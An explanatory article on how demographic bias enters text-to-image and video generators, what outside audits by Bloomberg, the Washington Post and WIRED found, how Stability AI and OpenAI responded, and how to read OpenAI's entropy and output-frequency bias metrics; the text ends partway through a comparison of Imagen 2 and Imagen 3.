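# How developers respond to documented bias in image models, and whether changing the training data reduces it

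## How image generators come to show some groups more than others

An image generator, which researchers also call a text-to-image model, produces pictures from a written prompt. Well-known examples include Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and the image tool inside ChatGPT. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

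Many prompts ask for a person without describing them. The image still has to show a particular face and skin tone, and across many images some groups appear far more often than others. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Stable Diffusion was prompted for "a person cleaning", every face had stereotypically feminine features. The software developers it depicted were white and male more often than software developers in the United States are. Reporters at Bloomberg found a similar pattern across occupations, according to *Stable Biases*, a news summary of their audit. Demographic skew is the gap between the mix of groups in a model's images and a stated mix, called the reference distribution.

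### What a prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a doctor" is underspecified because it asks for a person without giving a sex, ethnicity or skin tone. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture must contain. For example, "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet" doesn't specify what people eat for breakfast or keep as pets where she lives. English also lets a writer mention a boss without giving the boss's sex, but a realistic portrait can rarely leave it out. When a prompt omits such details, a model "is likely to revert to correlations in its training data".

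Hutchinson and colleagues see two ways for a generator to handle a vague prompt. It can keep the picture equally vague, with a stick figure or a person facing away. Or it can return a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, so that a request for "a boss" yields many different people. They think the second is usually more practical, but someone has to decide which readings to include.

### How the model turns words into a picture

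A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that the rest of the model can use. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, a model that OpenAI built to connect images with language. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs gathered from the internet. Its two encoders, one for images and one for text, are trained together, and each turns its input into a vector. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own caption, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairings.

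CLIP therefore places a word close to the pictures that people publish with it, and so reproduces their habits in pairing words with pictures. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men.

A denoising network produces the picture. During training, developers add random noise to a picture and have the network predict that noise from the noisy version and the caption. They minimise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, p)‖², where ε is the added noise, ε_θ the network's prediction, x_t the noisy picture at step t and p the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

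Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium seems to settle a picture's layout and lighting early and fill in clothing, hair and colour gradually. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) ran the generator for 28 steps and trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's internal activity partway through. By step 6, the language model's answers about layout and lighting were already nearly as good as they would get, while its answers about clothing, hair and colour improved much more in later steps.

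Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers that determine a person's sex, age and race in an older version, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with a separate classifier, and tested how well each layer's activity predicted the labels. Layers in which parts of the developing image influence one another (self-attention) generally predicted the labels better than layers through which the text enters (cross-attention). This makes sense because the text is the same for every image generated from a given prompt. It can affect the odds of showing a man or a woman, but whether a particular image shows one or the other depends on the starting noise. Pushing the activity of two to four self-attention layers in a chosen direction also changed the mix of people in the images,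 so these layers influence who appears.

### "A photo of a doctor", stage by stage

Skew can enter, or a developer can alter it, at seven points in building and using an image generator. The first four come before a user writes a prompt.

The first stage is data collection. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the public dataset behind early Stable Diffusion. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, the description that a web author attaches for screen readers and search engines. What the model can learn about doctors therefore depends on who appears in pictures that web authors label "doctor", not on who practises medicine. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 web domains, mostly shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts, supply about 36%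 of one LAION subset of about 1.2 billion images. Stable Diffusion's developers acknowledge in the version 1 model card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that the captions were mainly English and that such models can "reinforce or exacerbate social biases".

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label people in 18,889 images from Google Conceptual Captions, an earlier web-scraped collection. The workers labeled 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women, and 62.5% as white. These labels are strangers' impressions from photographs, and the people pictured might describe themselves differently.

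Schuhmann and colleagues then filtered the scraped pairs, discarding every English pair whose image and caption scored below 0.28 on CLIP's similarity measure and using a slightly lower threshold for other languages. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion. A photograph of a doctor stays in the dataset only if CLIP scores it as a good match for its caption, so CLIP's associations shape the dataset before CLIP encodes any user's prompt.

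Stability AI filtered the images again, using a model that predicts how attractive viewers will find each one. Taylor and colleagues compared captions above and below a high score of 6.5 and found that images with captions mentioning women passed more often than chance, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. About 15,700 captions in the top-scoring set contain "woman" or "women", compared with 102 that contain "gay" or "gays". The result does not apply directly to Stable Diffusion, because version 1.4 used a looser cut-off of 5, according to its checkpoint list on Hugging Face. Filters against harmful content can also change the mix of groups. OpenAI found that filtering amplified bias in DALL-E 2's data, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023).

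In the main training run, the network learns from the data that remains. The formula above does not refer to sex or ethnicity. If 80 of every 100 doctor pictures show men, a network that fits the data perfectly will draw men about 80% of the time when asked for a doctor. Real networks fit imperfectly and can exaggerate the imbalance in the training data, which is called bias amplification.

In post-training, a developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which can target what it shows when a prompt says only "doctor". In one method, described by Zaleska and colleagues, the developer generates images with the prompt "a face of a young doctor", relabels them "a face of a doctor", and trains the model on the relabelled pairs. Replacing "young" with "woman" would push the model towards showing women when the prompt doesn't specify the doctor's sex. In their test, though,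 this kind of training barely changed the balance between the sexes.

The user's prompt enters only at this stage, and many hosted products change it before it reaches the image model. Prompt rewriting can turn "a photo of a doctor" into a longer text that names a sex or ethnicity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes another kind of preparation, a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before producing the final image.

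Sampling is the run from noise to picture. Different starting noise gives a different doctor, so a single image is very weak evidence of skew. Most systems also apply guidance. Stable Diffusion's developers dropped the caption from 10% of training examples, so that the network learned to remove noise with and without text. At sampling time the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

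guided prediction = prediction without text + w × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

A larger guidance weight w makes each picture match the prompt more closely and reduces variety between pictures. If the network already produces more men than women for "doctor", strong guidance may well increase the proportion of men.

Output filters act last, withholding finished pictures. Garcia and colleagues generated 4,614 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and its safety checker flagged 36. Women appeared in 35% of the source images for these prompts but in about 52% of the flagged images. With only 36 flagged images, the second figure could easily shift, and the test could not show whether the generator made more unsafe images of women or the checker flagged women more readily. Either way, a filter that withholds pictures of women at a higher rate lowers their share of the pictures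 users receive.

### What an outsider can inspect

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A hosted product runs on the company's servers, and users send it prompts and get images back.

| Stage | Open-weight model | Hosted product |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Full inspection only if the developer also releases or identifies the data | General description at most |
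| Filtering | Testable if the filter and the data are public | General description at most |
| Main training | Weights and internal activity open to study | Hidden |
| Post-training | Visible by comparison if the developer releases earlier checkpoints | Hidden |
| Prompt rewriting | None unless the user's software adds it | Visible only if the product displays the new text |
| Sampling | User controls the noise, steps and guidance | Mostly under the company's control |
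| Output filters | User can test them or switch them off | Visible mainly as refusals and missing images |

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Researchers could search the LAION data used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, Taylor and colleagues note that the developers disclosed little more on the model card than their use of synthetic data and filtered public data. Outsiders can therefore study that model's internals in detail but can't count how many images of doctors it was trained on.

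Developers disclose less about hosted products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists its data sources as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It also describes checks that can refuse a request before generation and others that can block the finished picture. The card gives test results for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, but none for demographic skew. Outside testers see only the combined effect of all seven stages. If the share of women among the doctors it depicts rises after an update, the cause could be new training data or a rewritten prompt.

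### Representation bias and association bias

Two different faults can hide behind the word "skew", and a fix for one may leave the other untouched. Representation bias concerns how often a group appears overall. Association bias concerns whether a group is tied to particular roles or traits, whatever its overall share. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give both a formula:

- Representation bias is the largest gap, over all groups, between a group's target share and its actual share.
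- Association bias is the largest difference, over all groups and roles, between how common a role is inside a group and how common it is outside it.

In an invented dataset of 100 images, 50 show women, all of them nurses, and 50 show men, all of them engineers. With a target of half women and half men, representation bias is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. All of the women and none of the men are nurses, so association bias is |1 − 0| = 1, the highest possible value. A model that learned this dataset faithfully would pass a test of gender balance with the prompt "a person" but show only women for "a nurse".

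A dataset can also have the reverse problem. Suppose 80 images show men and 20 show women, and half of each group are nurses. Representation bias is then 0.3 and association bias is 0. Adding pictures of women would fix this dataset. Adding them to the first dataset would upset the balance of men and women, which was already right, and would not help if the new women were also nurses.

Real collections tend to have some imbalance both in how often groups appear and in what they are shown doing. In the pictures that Garcia and colleagues labelled, men outnumbered women by 28.5 percentage points. Of the women, 42.8% were posing, compared with 21% of the men. Of the men, 26.9% were doing sports, compared with 5.1% of the women.

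### Choosing a reference distribution

Auditors commonly set the target share in the first formula to an equal share for every group, the group's share of workers in the occupation named in the prompt, or its share of the world's population.

Whether a generator counts as skewed can depend on the benchmark. If women make up 40% of the doctors in its images and 40% of the doctors in the country, the generator shows no skew relative to workforce statistics, but women are ten percentage points short of an equal share. Using world population as the benchmark gives nearly the same result as equal shares for sex, since about half of all people are women, but not for ethnicity. Equal shares across seven ethnic categories would give each about 14% of the images, however many people belong to it, and merging two categories would change that percentage.

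Bianchi and colleagues compared generated images of occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This sets a high bar for calling a model biased, because a model that shows fewer women than the actual workforce cannot be defended as reflecting it. It also ties the standard to one country, and a model could meet it while reproducing the effects of whatever kept women out of a profession. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open in their definition because the right one may vary with context, though they argue that a model should favour no group when it has no relevant evidence about which one is meant. World population is an appealing target for a product with users everywhere, but it is a poor fit for a prompt about a village clinic in Japan.

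More measurement will not settle which of these is correct. Workforce figures can show what a profession looks like today, but whether pictures of it should look the same is a judgment about values. Hugging Face asks whose values a developer programs into a model that is meant to show society as it ought to be.

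## What outside audits found and how companies answered

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) was an external audit, a test of a company's model by outside researchers or journalists. Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass compared 5,100 images from Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 17 prompts, mainly with the makeup of the US workforce. Seven prompts named jobs that usually pay well in the United States, such as "judge" and "CEO", and seven named jobs that usually pay badly, such as "fast-food worker". The other three were "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist".

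The reporters averaged the colour of the facial skin in each image and used the result to assign the face to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. They treated types 1 to 3 as lighter skin and types 4 to 6 as darker. A team of reporters also looked at every image and recorded whether the person appeared to be a man or a woman. They did this by hand because software that guesses sex from a photograph often mistakes women of colour for men.

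Across the whole set, the model drew almost three men for every woman. Bloomberg compared some prompts directly with official figures:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion's images | US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | About 3% women | 34% of judges are women |
| CEO, lawyer | More than 80% lighter skin | More than 80% are White |
| Fast-food worker | 70% darker skin | 70% are White |
| Social worker | 68% darker skin | 65% are White |
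| Inmate | More than 80% darker skin | Less than half of prisoners are people of colour |

Three per cent of 300 images is only nine, so chance could have moved the figure by a few points, but the model's underlying rate almost certainly lies between 2% and 6%, far below 34%. For judges, Bloomberg therefore had clear evidence that the model amplified bias relative to the actual workforce. The skin-tone comparisons are less precise because, as Bloomberg points out, the government records race and the images show only skin colour. They are reliable enough to establish a gap as wide as the one for fast-food workers, but not one of five or ten points.

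Women with darker skin fared worst. They made up most of the images for "social worker", "fast-food worker" and "dishwasher-worker". Among the well-paid jobs, only "judge" produced more than one image of a woman with the darkest skin type. For "terrorist", the model repeatedly generated men with dark facial hair, often wearing head coverings. Bloomberg didn't count beards or religious dress, so its percentages don't measure that stereotype.

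### Stability AI's first answer

A Stability AI spokesperson replied by email that all AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on". By releasing its models openly, the company aimed to work with other developers to "improve bias evaluation techniques" and to find solutions "beyond basic prompt modification". It also had an initiative to build open models trained on "datasets specific to different countries and cultures", which the spokesperson said would reduce biases caused by overrepresentation in general datasets.

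Bloomberg adds that the company had not yet begun training those models.

Stability AI had said much the same thing in May 2023, a month before Bloomberg published its audit. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a written statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the company said that more representative datasets "can help to mitigate the risk of bias" and described work on improving dataset quality. Bloomberg's findings therefore did not prompt the company's promise about data, and the company did not change the promise in response to them.

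The promise also addresses only part of the findings. A model trained on pictures from Kenya would presumably show Kenyan judges, which would help with the overrepresentation of some ethnic groups. But if pictures of judges on Kenyan websites mostly show men, the model would still draw mostly men. Sorting training data by country doesn't directly address Bloomberg's firmest result, which was about women in particular jobs, a case of association bias.

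Canva, a design company that had built Stable Diffusion into its product, also responded to Bloomberg. Danny Wu, its head of AI products, said that users had made 114 million images with the model and that Canva was working on a "de-biased" version, which it expected to deploy soon.

### Stable Diffusion XL, five months later

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion XL in July 2023. That November, Nitasha Tiku, Kevin Schaul and Szu Yu Chen tested the model for The Washington Post's *This is how AI image generators see the world*. The company told them it had invested significantly in reducing bias in the model.

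The Post found that the model had improved but still amplified outdated Western stereotypes and extended them to ordinary objects such as toys and homes. An audit that covers only people, like Bloomberg's, would miss the stereotypes in objects. For example, a model could show as many women as men for every job and still draw every house in a poor country as a shack.

The company's claim and the Post's findings can both be true. The company said it had invested in the problem but, in the Post's account, didn't say how much less biased the model became. Unlike the models promised in June, which didn't exist yet, this one was finished, so anyone could give it and its predecessor the same prompts and compare the results.

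Pratyusha Kalluri, one of the Stanford researchers behind the study of "a person cleaning" described earlier, told the Post that developers were "playing whack-a-mole", responding to whatever drew the most attention. If Kalluri is right, a new version should improve most on prompts that journalists have already published and much less on similar ones they haven't. The Post's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a general improvement that was too small would also leave many stereotypes in place.

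OpenAI and Stability AI both said they had introduced earlier fixes such as blocking prompts likely to produce offensive images, according to MIT Technology Review's *See how biased AI image models are for yourself*. This kind of filter could not have reduced the skew that Bloomberg measured for most of these prompts, because no developer would block a prompt like "a judge".

### Sora, with ten videos per prompt

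For *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), WIRED tested OpenAI's video generator, Sora, which works much like an image generator but turns noise into many frames at once. Reporters wrote 25 prompts with help from researchers and ran each one ten times, producing 250 videos. They stopped at ten partly to limit the environmental impact. They then recorded the apparent sex, skin colour and age group of each person shown.

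The reporters wanted control over the wording, so they kept the prompts short and avoided Sora's "storyboard" mode, which expands prompts into long descriptions. They may still not have had full control, because the Sora editor uses a language model to rewrite the text users submit, according to OpenAI's safety document for the product, the *Sora System Card* (2024). WIRED therefore measured the whole product, including any rewriting.

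None of the videos for "a pilot" showed a woman, and all ten for "a flight attendant" did. CEOs, college professors, political leaders and religious leaders were all men, while nurses, receptionists and childcare workers were all women. Half of the women in the job videos were smiling, and none of the men were.

Ten videos are a small sample for judging a single job. If women made up 10% of the pilots Sora draws, a batch of ten would include none about 35% of the time, so the result for pilots can't show that Sora depicts a smaller share of women than airlines employ. But if Sora chose men and women with equal probability, ten videos would all show the same sex only about once in 500 batches, and WIRED saw this or something very close to it for nine jobs. That rules out equal shares, but WIRED didn't compare its results with the real workforce, so they don't establish how far Sora departs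 from it.

Skin tone varied more. Half of the political leaders had darker skin, though most of the pilots, professors and flight attendants had lighter skin. When a prompt didn't specify ethnicity, people usually appeared to be either Black or white.

WIRED also found a different kind of failure, in which the user had stated what to show and Sora didn't show it:

- "A white person running" produced four videos of a Black runner in white clothes.
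- "A fat person running" produced seven videos of people who were clearly not fat.
- "An interracial relationship" produced seven videos of Black couples. When the reporters asked for one Black and one white partner, half of the videos still showed two Black people, with one in a white shirt and the other in a black shirt.
- "A disabled person" produced ten people in wheelchairs, none of them moving.

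The first three prompts already name the group, so a product can't fix the result by adding one to the user's text. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University points out that users can't fix these failures with the obvious remedy of explicitly asking for something less stereotyped.

The prompt "a family having dinner" was an exception, as four of its ten videos appeared to show two fathers. William Agnew, also at Carnegie Mellon, suspects that Sora could produce people who looked like family members but had trouble combining them into a scene. If he is right, a tally of diverse results would have included videos that were diverse only by mistake.

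Leah Anise, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied by email that the company has "safety teams dedicated to researching and reducing bias, and other risks". Anise called bias an industry-wide issue and said OpenAI wanted to further reduce the number of harmful videos. The company was researching how to change its training data and adjust users' prompts to make Sora's videos less biased. OpenAI declined to give more details, except to confirm that the videos don't depend on any information Sora might have about the user's identity.

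### What OpenAI had published before anyone asked

To its credit, OpenAI disclosed bias in its image generator DALL-E 2 before any allegations came out, according to *No quick fix*, a news article reposted by America's Black Holocaust Museum. When the company gave a limited group of users access in April 2022, it also published a document called "Risks and Limitations" with examples of the bias. The caption "a builder" produced only men, and "a flight attendant" produced only women. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reports that, in the same material, "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits.

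OpenAI knew by April 2022 that DALL-E 2 drew every flight attendant as a woman. Almost three years later, WIRED got the same result from Sora. Disclosing the bias had not kept it out of a later product, though Sora is a different model, so the repetition doesn't prove that work on DALL-E 2 had failed.

Sora's system card, published in December 2024 before WIRED's audit, also discusses bias. In it, OpenAI commits to reducing biases through "prompt refinements, feedback loops, and the ongoing identification of effective mitigations", and names body image and demographic representation as difficulties. It adds that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". The caution was reasonable, since Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people earlier that year after an overcorrection. The card's passage on bias does not mention training data, but Anise did when replying to WIRED three months later,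 so the audit drew out some new information.

### How much each kind of answer is worth

In its remark about datasets, Stability AI partly explained the bias and partly placed the cause elsewhere. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, asked in Bloomberg's article whether responsibility lay with the people who provide the dataset, the people who train the model or the people who create images with it. The first two groups are hard to separate for Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI took its images from LAION but removed pornography and, as described earlier, selected for attractiveness. Since the company could filter billions of images by those criteria, it also had some power over who appeared in them.

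If a model's biases are "representative" of its data, as the remark also claims, the skew in its images should match the skew in its training set. Bloomberg's audit can't test this because it compared the images with the workforce, not with LAION. The model could be reproducing LAION's imbalance exactly or making it worse. OpenAI was more careful, attributing DALL-E 2's biases to the training data "and the way in which the model is trained".

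OpenAI accurately describes bias as industry-wide, and WIRED itself thought its findings were unlikely to be limited to one model. But customers need to know whether Sora is better or worse than its competitors, which OpenAI's description doesn't address.

Stability AI's appeal to openness is better supported. Bloomberg chose Stable Diffusion because the model was free and transparent, unlike DALL-E and Midjourney, and Canva could attempt its own correction for the same reason. Openness also attracts scrutiny that closed competitors avoid, so counting published audits could easily make the most open developer look like the worst one. Still, releasing a model lets others evaluate and repair it but doesn't require anyone to, and a correction in the next version doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

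A statement that a company has teams researching bias is harder to test. It is probably true of OpenAI, but nothing Sora generates could disprove it.

Promises about data have become more explicit over time. In June 2023 Stability AI described models it had not started to train, and in March 2025 OpenAI was researching how to change its training data. The clearest promise came in October 2025, in response to a complaint from Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer from Australia. She had asked ChatGPT for a picture of herself without her left forearm, but over the summer it kept producing a woman with two arms or with a metal prosthesis. By early October, after the BBC had looked into the problem, the same request worked.

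OpenAI told the BBC that it had "made meaningful improvements" to its image model and was still working on fair representation. According to the BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, the company was changing its post-training and "adding more diverse examples" to reduce bias over time. Adding examples is a form of dataset diversification, which means adding, removing or reweighting training examples to change which groups appear and in what roles. OpenAI didn't say which groups the new examples show, how many there are, or whether they are used in the main training run or in post-training.

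Smith's picture shows that the product changed, but it doesn't fill those gaps, because new examples, a different training method or better handling of the prompt could each have produced the result. The change was also incomplete. Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye, asked ChatGPT only to blur the background of a photograph, but it also evened out her eyes. It did so even after she explained her condition and told it to leave her face alone.

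Some critics doubt that companies should be promising more data. Amy Gaeta of the University of Cambridge told WIRED that each newly detected bias could become a justification for scraping more data. Reva Schwartz, an AI researcher, thinks that neither more data nor more computing power will solve the problem, and wants companies to work with outside specialists and test their products on a wide range of ordinary people. Experiments can help settle whether Schwartz is right about data, but Gaeta's objection would hold even if adding data worked.

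OpenAI refused to give WIRED details, except to say that Sora's videos don't depend on the user's identity. That claim is specific enough to test by running the same prompts from several accounts. It also supports WIRED's case because, if true, it means the reporters' own profiles didn't cause the skew they found.

### Which replies an outsider could check

To check a company's promise, an outsider needs a way to test the model and needs to know what the company will measure, what result it is aiming for and when to look. The table applies these criteria to the replies above and to a statement OpenAI made in July 2022, after early users had tried DALL-E 2.

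| Reply | Metric | Target | Date | Means of checking offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* | How often users called the images diverse | Diversity of the world's population | In effect that day | None; the evaluation was internal |
| Stability AI to Bloomberg | None | None | None | Open weights, once the models exist |
| Canva to Bloomberg | None | "De-biased", undefined | "Near future" | None |
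| Stability AI to The Washington Post | None | None | Model already released | Open weights |
| OpenAI to WIRED | None | "Less biased", undefined | None | None |
| OpenAI to the BBC | None | "Reduce bias", undefined | "Over time" | None |

OpenAI's 2022 statement is the only one with a number, so none of the replies that promise different training data includes one. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL-E's images included people of diverse backgrounds after it introduced a new technique. It gave no starting point, so the share of users who said so could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also named the world's population as its reference distribution, which none of the later replies did. But OpenAI applied the technique at the product level, to prompts that didn't specify race or gender, and did not present it as a change to the training data.

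A company may have good reasons for being vague with a journalist, since a spokesperson can't design an evaluation by email and a firm target invites criticism from people who would have chosen another. Neither reason applies to a system card, which a company prepares in its own time. Sora's card reports how well a classifier recognises children, based on 4,974 images, close to the number Bloomberg examined, and gives separate accuracy figures for realistic and fictitious children and adults. The card also gives results for nudity and deceptive election content, but none for the sex or ethnicity of the people Sora depicts. OpenAI has since published such figures for one of its image generators.

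## How developers measure bias in their own image models

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The accompanying safety document, *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), reports the sex, race and skin tone of the people in the model's images and compares them with results from its predecessor, DALL·E 3. This is probably the most detailed evaluation of demographic skew that a developer has published for its own image generator.

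DALL·E 3 turns noise into a picture, whereas GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. According to a footnote in the card, some prompts never led the chat model to call DALL·E 3, so OpenAI evidently tested the older model through a chat product. ChatGPT rewrites prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, so the rewriting probably affected its results. If GPT-4o's images are more varied, the cause could be its training data, its design or its handling of prompts, and the comparison can't separate them.

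### Twenty images for every prompt

OpenAI used two sets of underspecified prompts. One asked for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and the other asked for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and used automated tools to sort the people shown by sex, by seven racial categories and by four bands of skin tone. It then reported three kinds of figures:

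- The class distribution is each group's share of the people shown across a whole prompt set.
- Heterogeneous output frequency is the share of prompts for which the 20 images include more than one group at least once.
- The entropy score measures how evenly the groups appear, from 0 when every image shows one group to 1 when all groups are equally common.

OpenAI gives the class distributions for information and expects the other two figures to be more useful for judging bias. The card describes the entropy score without a formula, but the standard way to put Shannon entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 is:

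entropy score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here k is the number of groups and each p is one group's share of the images. A group that never appears adds nothing to the sum. For 20 images and two sexes, a 10/10 split scores 1, 15/5 scores 0.81, 19/1 scores 0.29, and 20/0 scores 0. OpenAI labels this number "skew" in the card, which is confusing because a higher score means less skew.

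| | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Entropy score for sex | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts showing both sexes | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Entropy score for race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
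| Prompts showing more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy score for skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Prompts showing more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on every entropy score and every heterogeneous output frequency. The improvement was much larger for race and skin tone than for sex, and OpenAI acknowledges that the images still show mostly men. The shares of men and women in DALL·E 3's group images add up to 96%, although OpenAI says it scaled all figures to total 100%. This gap is too small to change the comparison.

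### One exception in twenty is enough

Heterogeneous output frequency is a lenient measure. If a model shows a woman in 5% of its images for "a doctor", the chance that 20 images all show men is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The prompt therefore has about a 64% chance of counting as heterogeneous. If the model shows a woman in 10% of its images, that chance rises to about 88%.

GPT-4o scored only 46% for sex, lower than it would have scored if every prompt had produced a 95 to 5 split. More than half of the prompts for individuals produced 20 people of the same sex.

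The measure is too lenient to be very useful for group prompts. Twenty pictures with three people in each show 60 people. If OpenAI counts all of them, and each has a 5% chance of being a woman, about 95% of prompts would include both sexes, which matches DALL·E 3's score. GPT-4o scored 100% on all three attributes, so the measure can't show whether later models do better on group prompts.

OpenAI notes that resampling a model many times gives better results. More samples would make the entropy score more precise, but would also raise the heterogeneous output frequency of any model that isn't completely one-sided. With 100 images per prompt, a model that showed women 5% of the time would count as heterogeneous on 99% of prompts. The frequency therefore means little unless the developer states how many images it generated per prompt, as OpenAI did.

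### When the total looks better than the prompts

If a model tested on ten occupations draws only men for eight and only women for two, women make up 20% of the people across the whole set. The entropy score is 0.72 for the whole set but 0 for each prompt.

GPT-4o's results follow a milder version of this pattern. A split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy score of 0.74, far above the 0.27 in the card. OpenAI probably calculated a score for each prompt and then averaged the scores, which fits its description of computing class probabilities from images made with the same prompt. If so, most prompts must be strongly skewed towards one sex, because a model would average about 0.27 if every prompt had a 95 to 5 split.

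The 46% figure supports the same conclusion without any assumption about averaging. If GPT-4o had shown women 21% of the time for every prompt, about 99% of prompts would have produced both sexes at least once. Women must therefore have appeared often for some prompts and rarely or never for others.

The two measures together also give a rough average score for the prompts that produced both sexes. The 54% of prompts that produced only one sex each score 0, so the remaining 46% must average about 0.59 to give an overall average of 0.27. This is close to the score for 17 people of one sex and three of the other. For DALL·E 3, the same calculation gives about 18 and two. Mixed prompts became more common and typically a little more balanced, but few can have come close to an even split.

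Doing the same calculation for race and skin tone shows that sex is the attribute most closely tied to the prompt:

| GPT-4o, individuals | Entropy score of the overall shares | Score in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Race | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Skin tone | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If every prompt produced the same mix of people, the two columns would match. The gap between them widens as the mix varies more from prompt to prompt, so it is a crude measure of association bias. The gap is nearly three times as large for sex as for race, so a user who asks GPT-4o for a picture of a nurse or a mechanic can probably guess the person's sex more reliably than their race. The card doesn't include the results for each prompt, which could confirm this.

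The results are different for group pictures, where the overall split is 56% men and 44% women. That split would score 0.99, and the card reports 0.95, so the gender balance can't vary much between prompts. Asking for three workers seems to produce a mix of men and women far more reliably than asking repeatedly for one worker.

### The score does not depend on who gained

OpenAI concludes in the card that GPT-4o "exhibits less bias than DALL·E 3" across all its metrics. But the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% in pictures of individuals and from 13% to 4% in pictures of groups, while the entropy score for race rose in both sets.

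The entropy score rose because the white share fell and the Black share grew from 0% to 19% for individuals, which made the overall mix more even. The formula uses only the sizes of the shares, so swapping the figures for Black and East Asian people would not change the score for the overall mix. A developer that tracks only entropy could therefore record an improvement even when one group has almost disappeared from the images.

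Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin did not benefit. They made up 0% of the images from both models, for both individuals and groups. These figures are rounded, so a few may have appeared. In 2022, OpenAI set the diversity of the world's population as the standard for DALL·E 2. These shares fall seriously short of that standard, as does the 2% share for East Asian people, since East Asia has about a fifth of the world's population.

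OpenAI no longer names a reference distribution. It says in the card that the data don't imply any "correct" or ideal balance, and it doesn't expect a model to score either 0 or 1. But it plans to use entropy and heterogeneous output frequency as key metrics and to raise both. Entropy is highest when every group has an equal share, so a developer that keeps raising entropy moves its model's output towards equal shares, even if it doesn't endorse them as a goal.

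That could eventually conflict with another of OpenAI's aims, to make images for vague prompts better suited to each user's location. A model that showed mostly Japanese doctors to users in Japan would meet that aim but score badly on entropy. For now the conflict matters little, at least for sex, because GPT-4o's average score of 0.27 is low by almost any standard. A model that showed women as 34% of judges, their actual share in the US, would score 0.92 for that prompt.

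### Google's two tests of Imagen 3

Google had published a similar evaluation seven months earlier. Its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) compares the image generator of that name with Imagen 2 in two tests.

Google's developers ran the first evaluation while building the model. They used general prompts for images of people and had classifiers label each person's apparent age, sex and skin tone, grouping skin tones into four bands of the ten-shade Monk scale. They also counted the prompts whose images all fell into the same category, which is the reverse of OpenAI's heterogeneous output frequency.

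| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine appearance | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Skin tones 1–3 (lightest) | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Skin tones 9–10 (darkest) | 0.8% | 1.6% |
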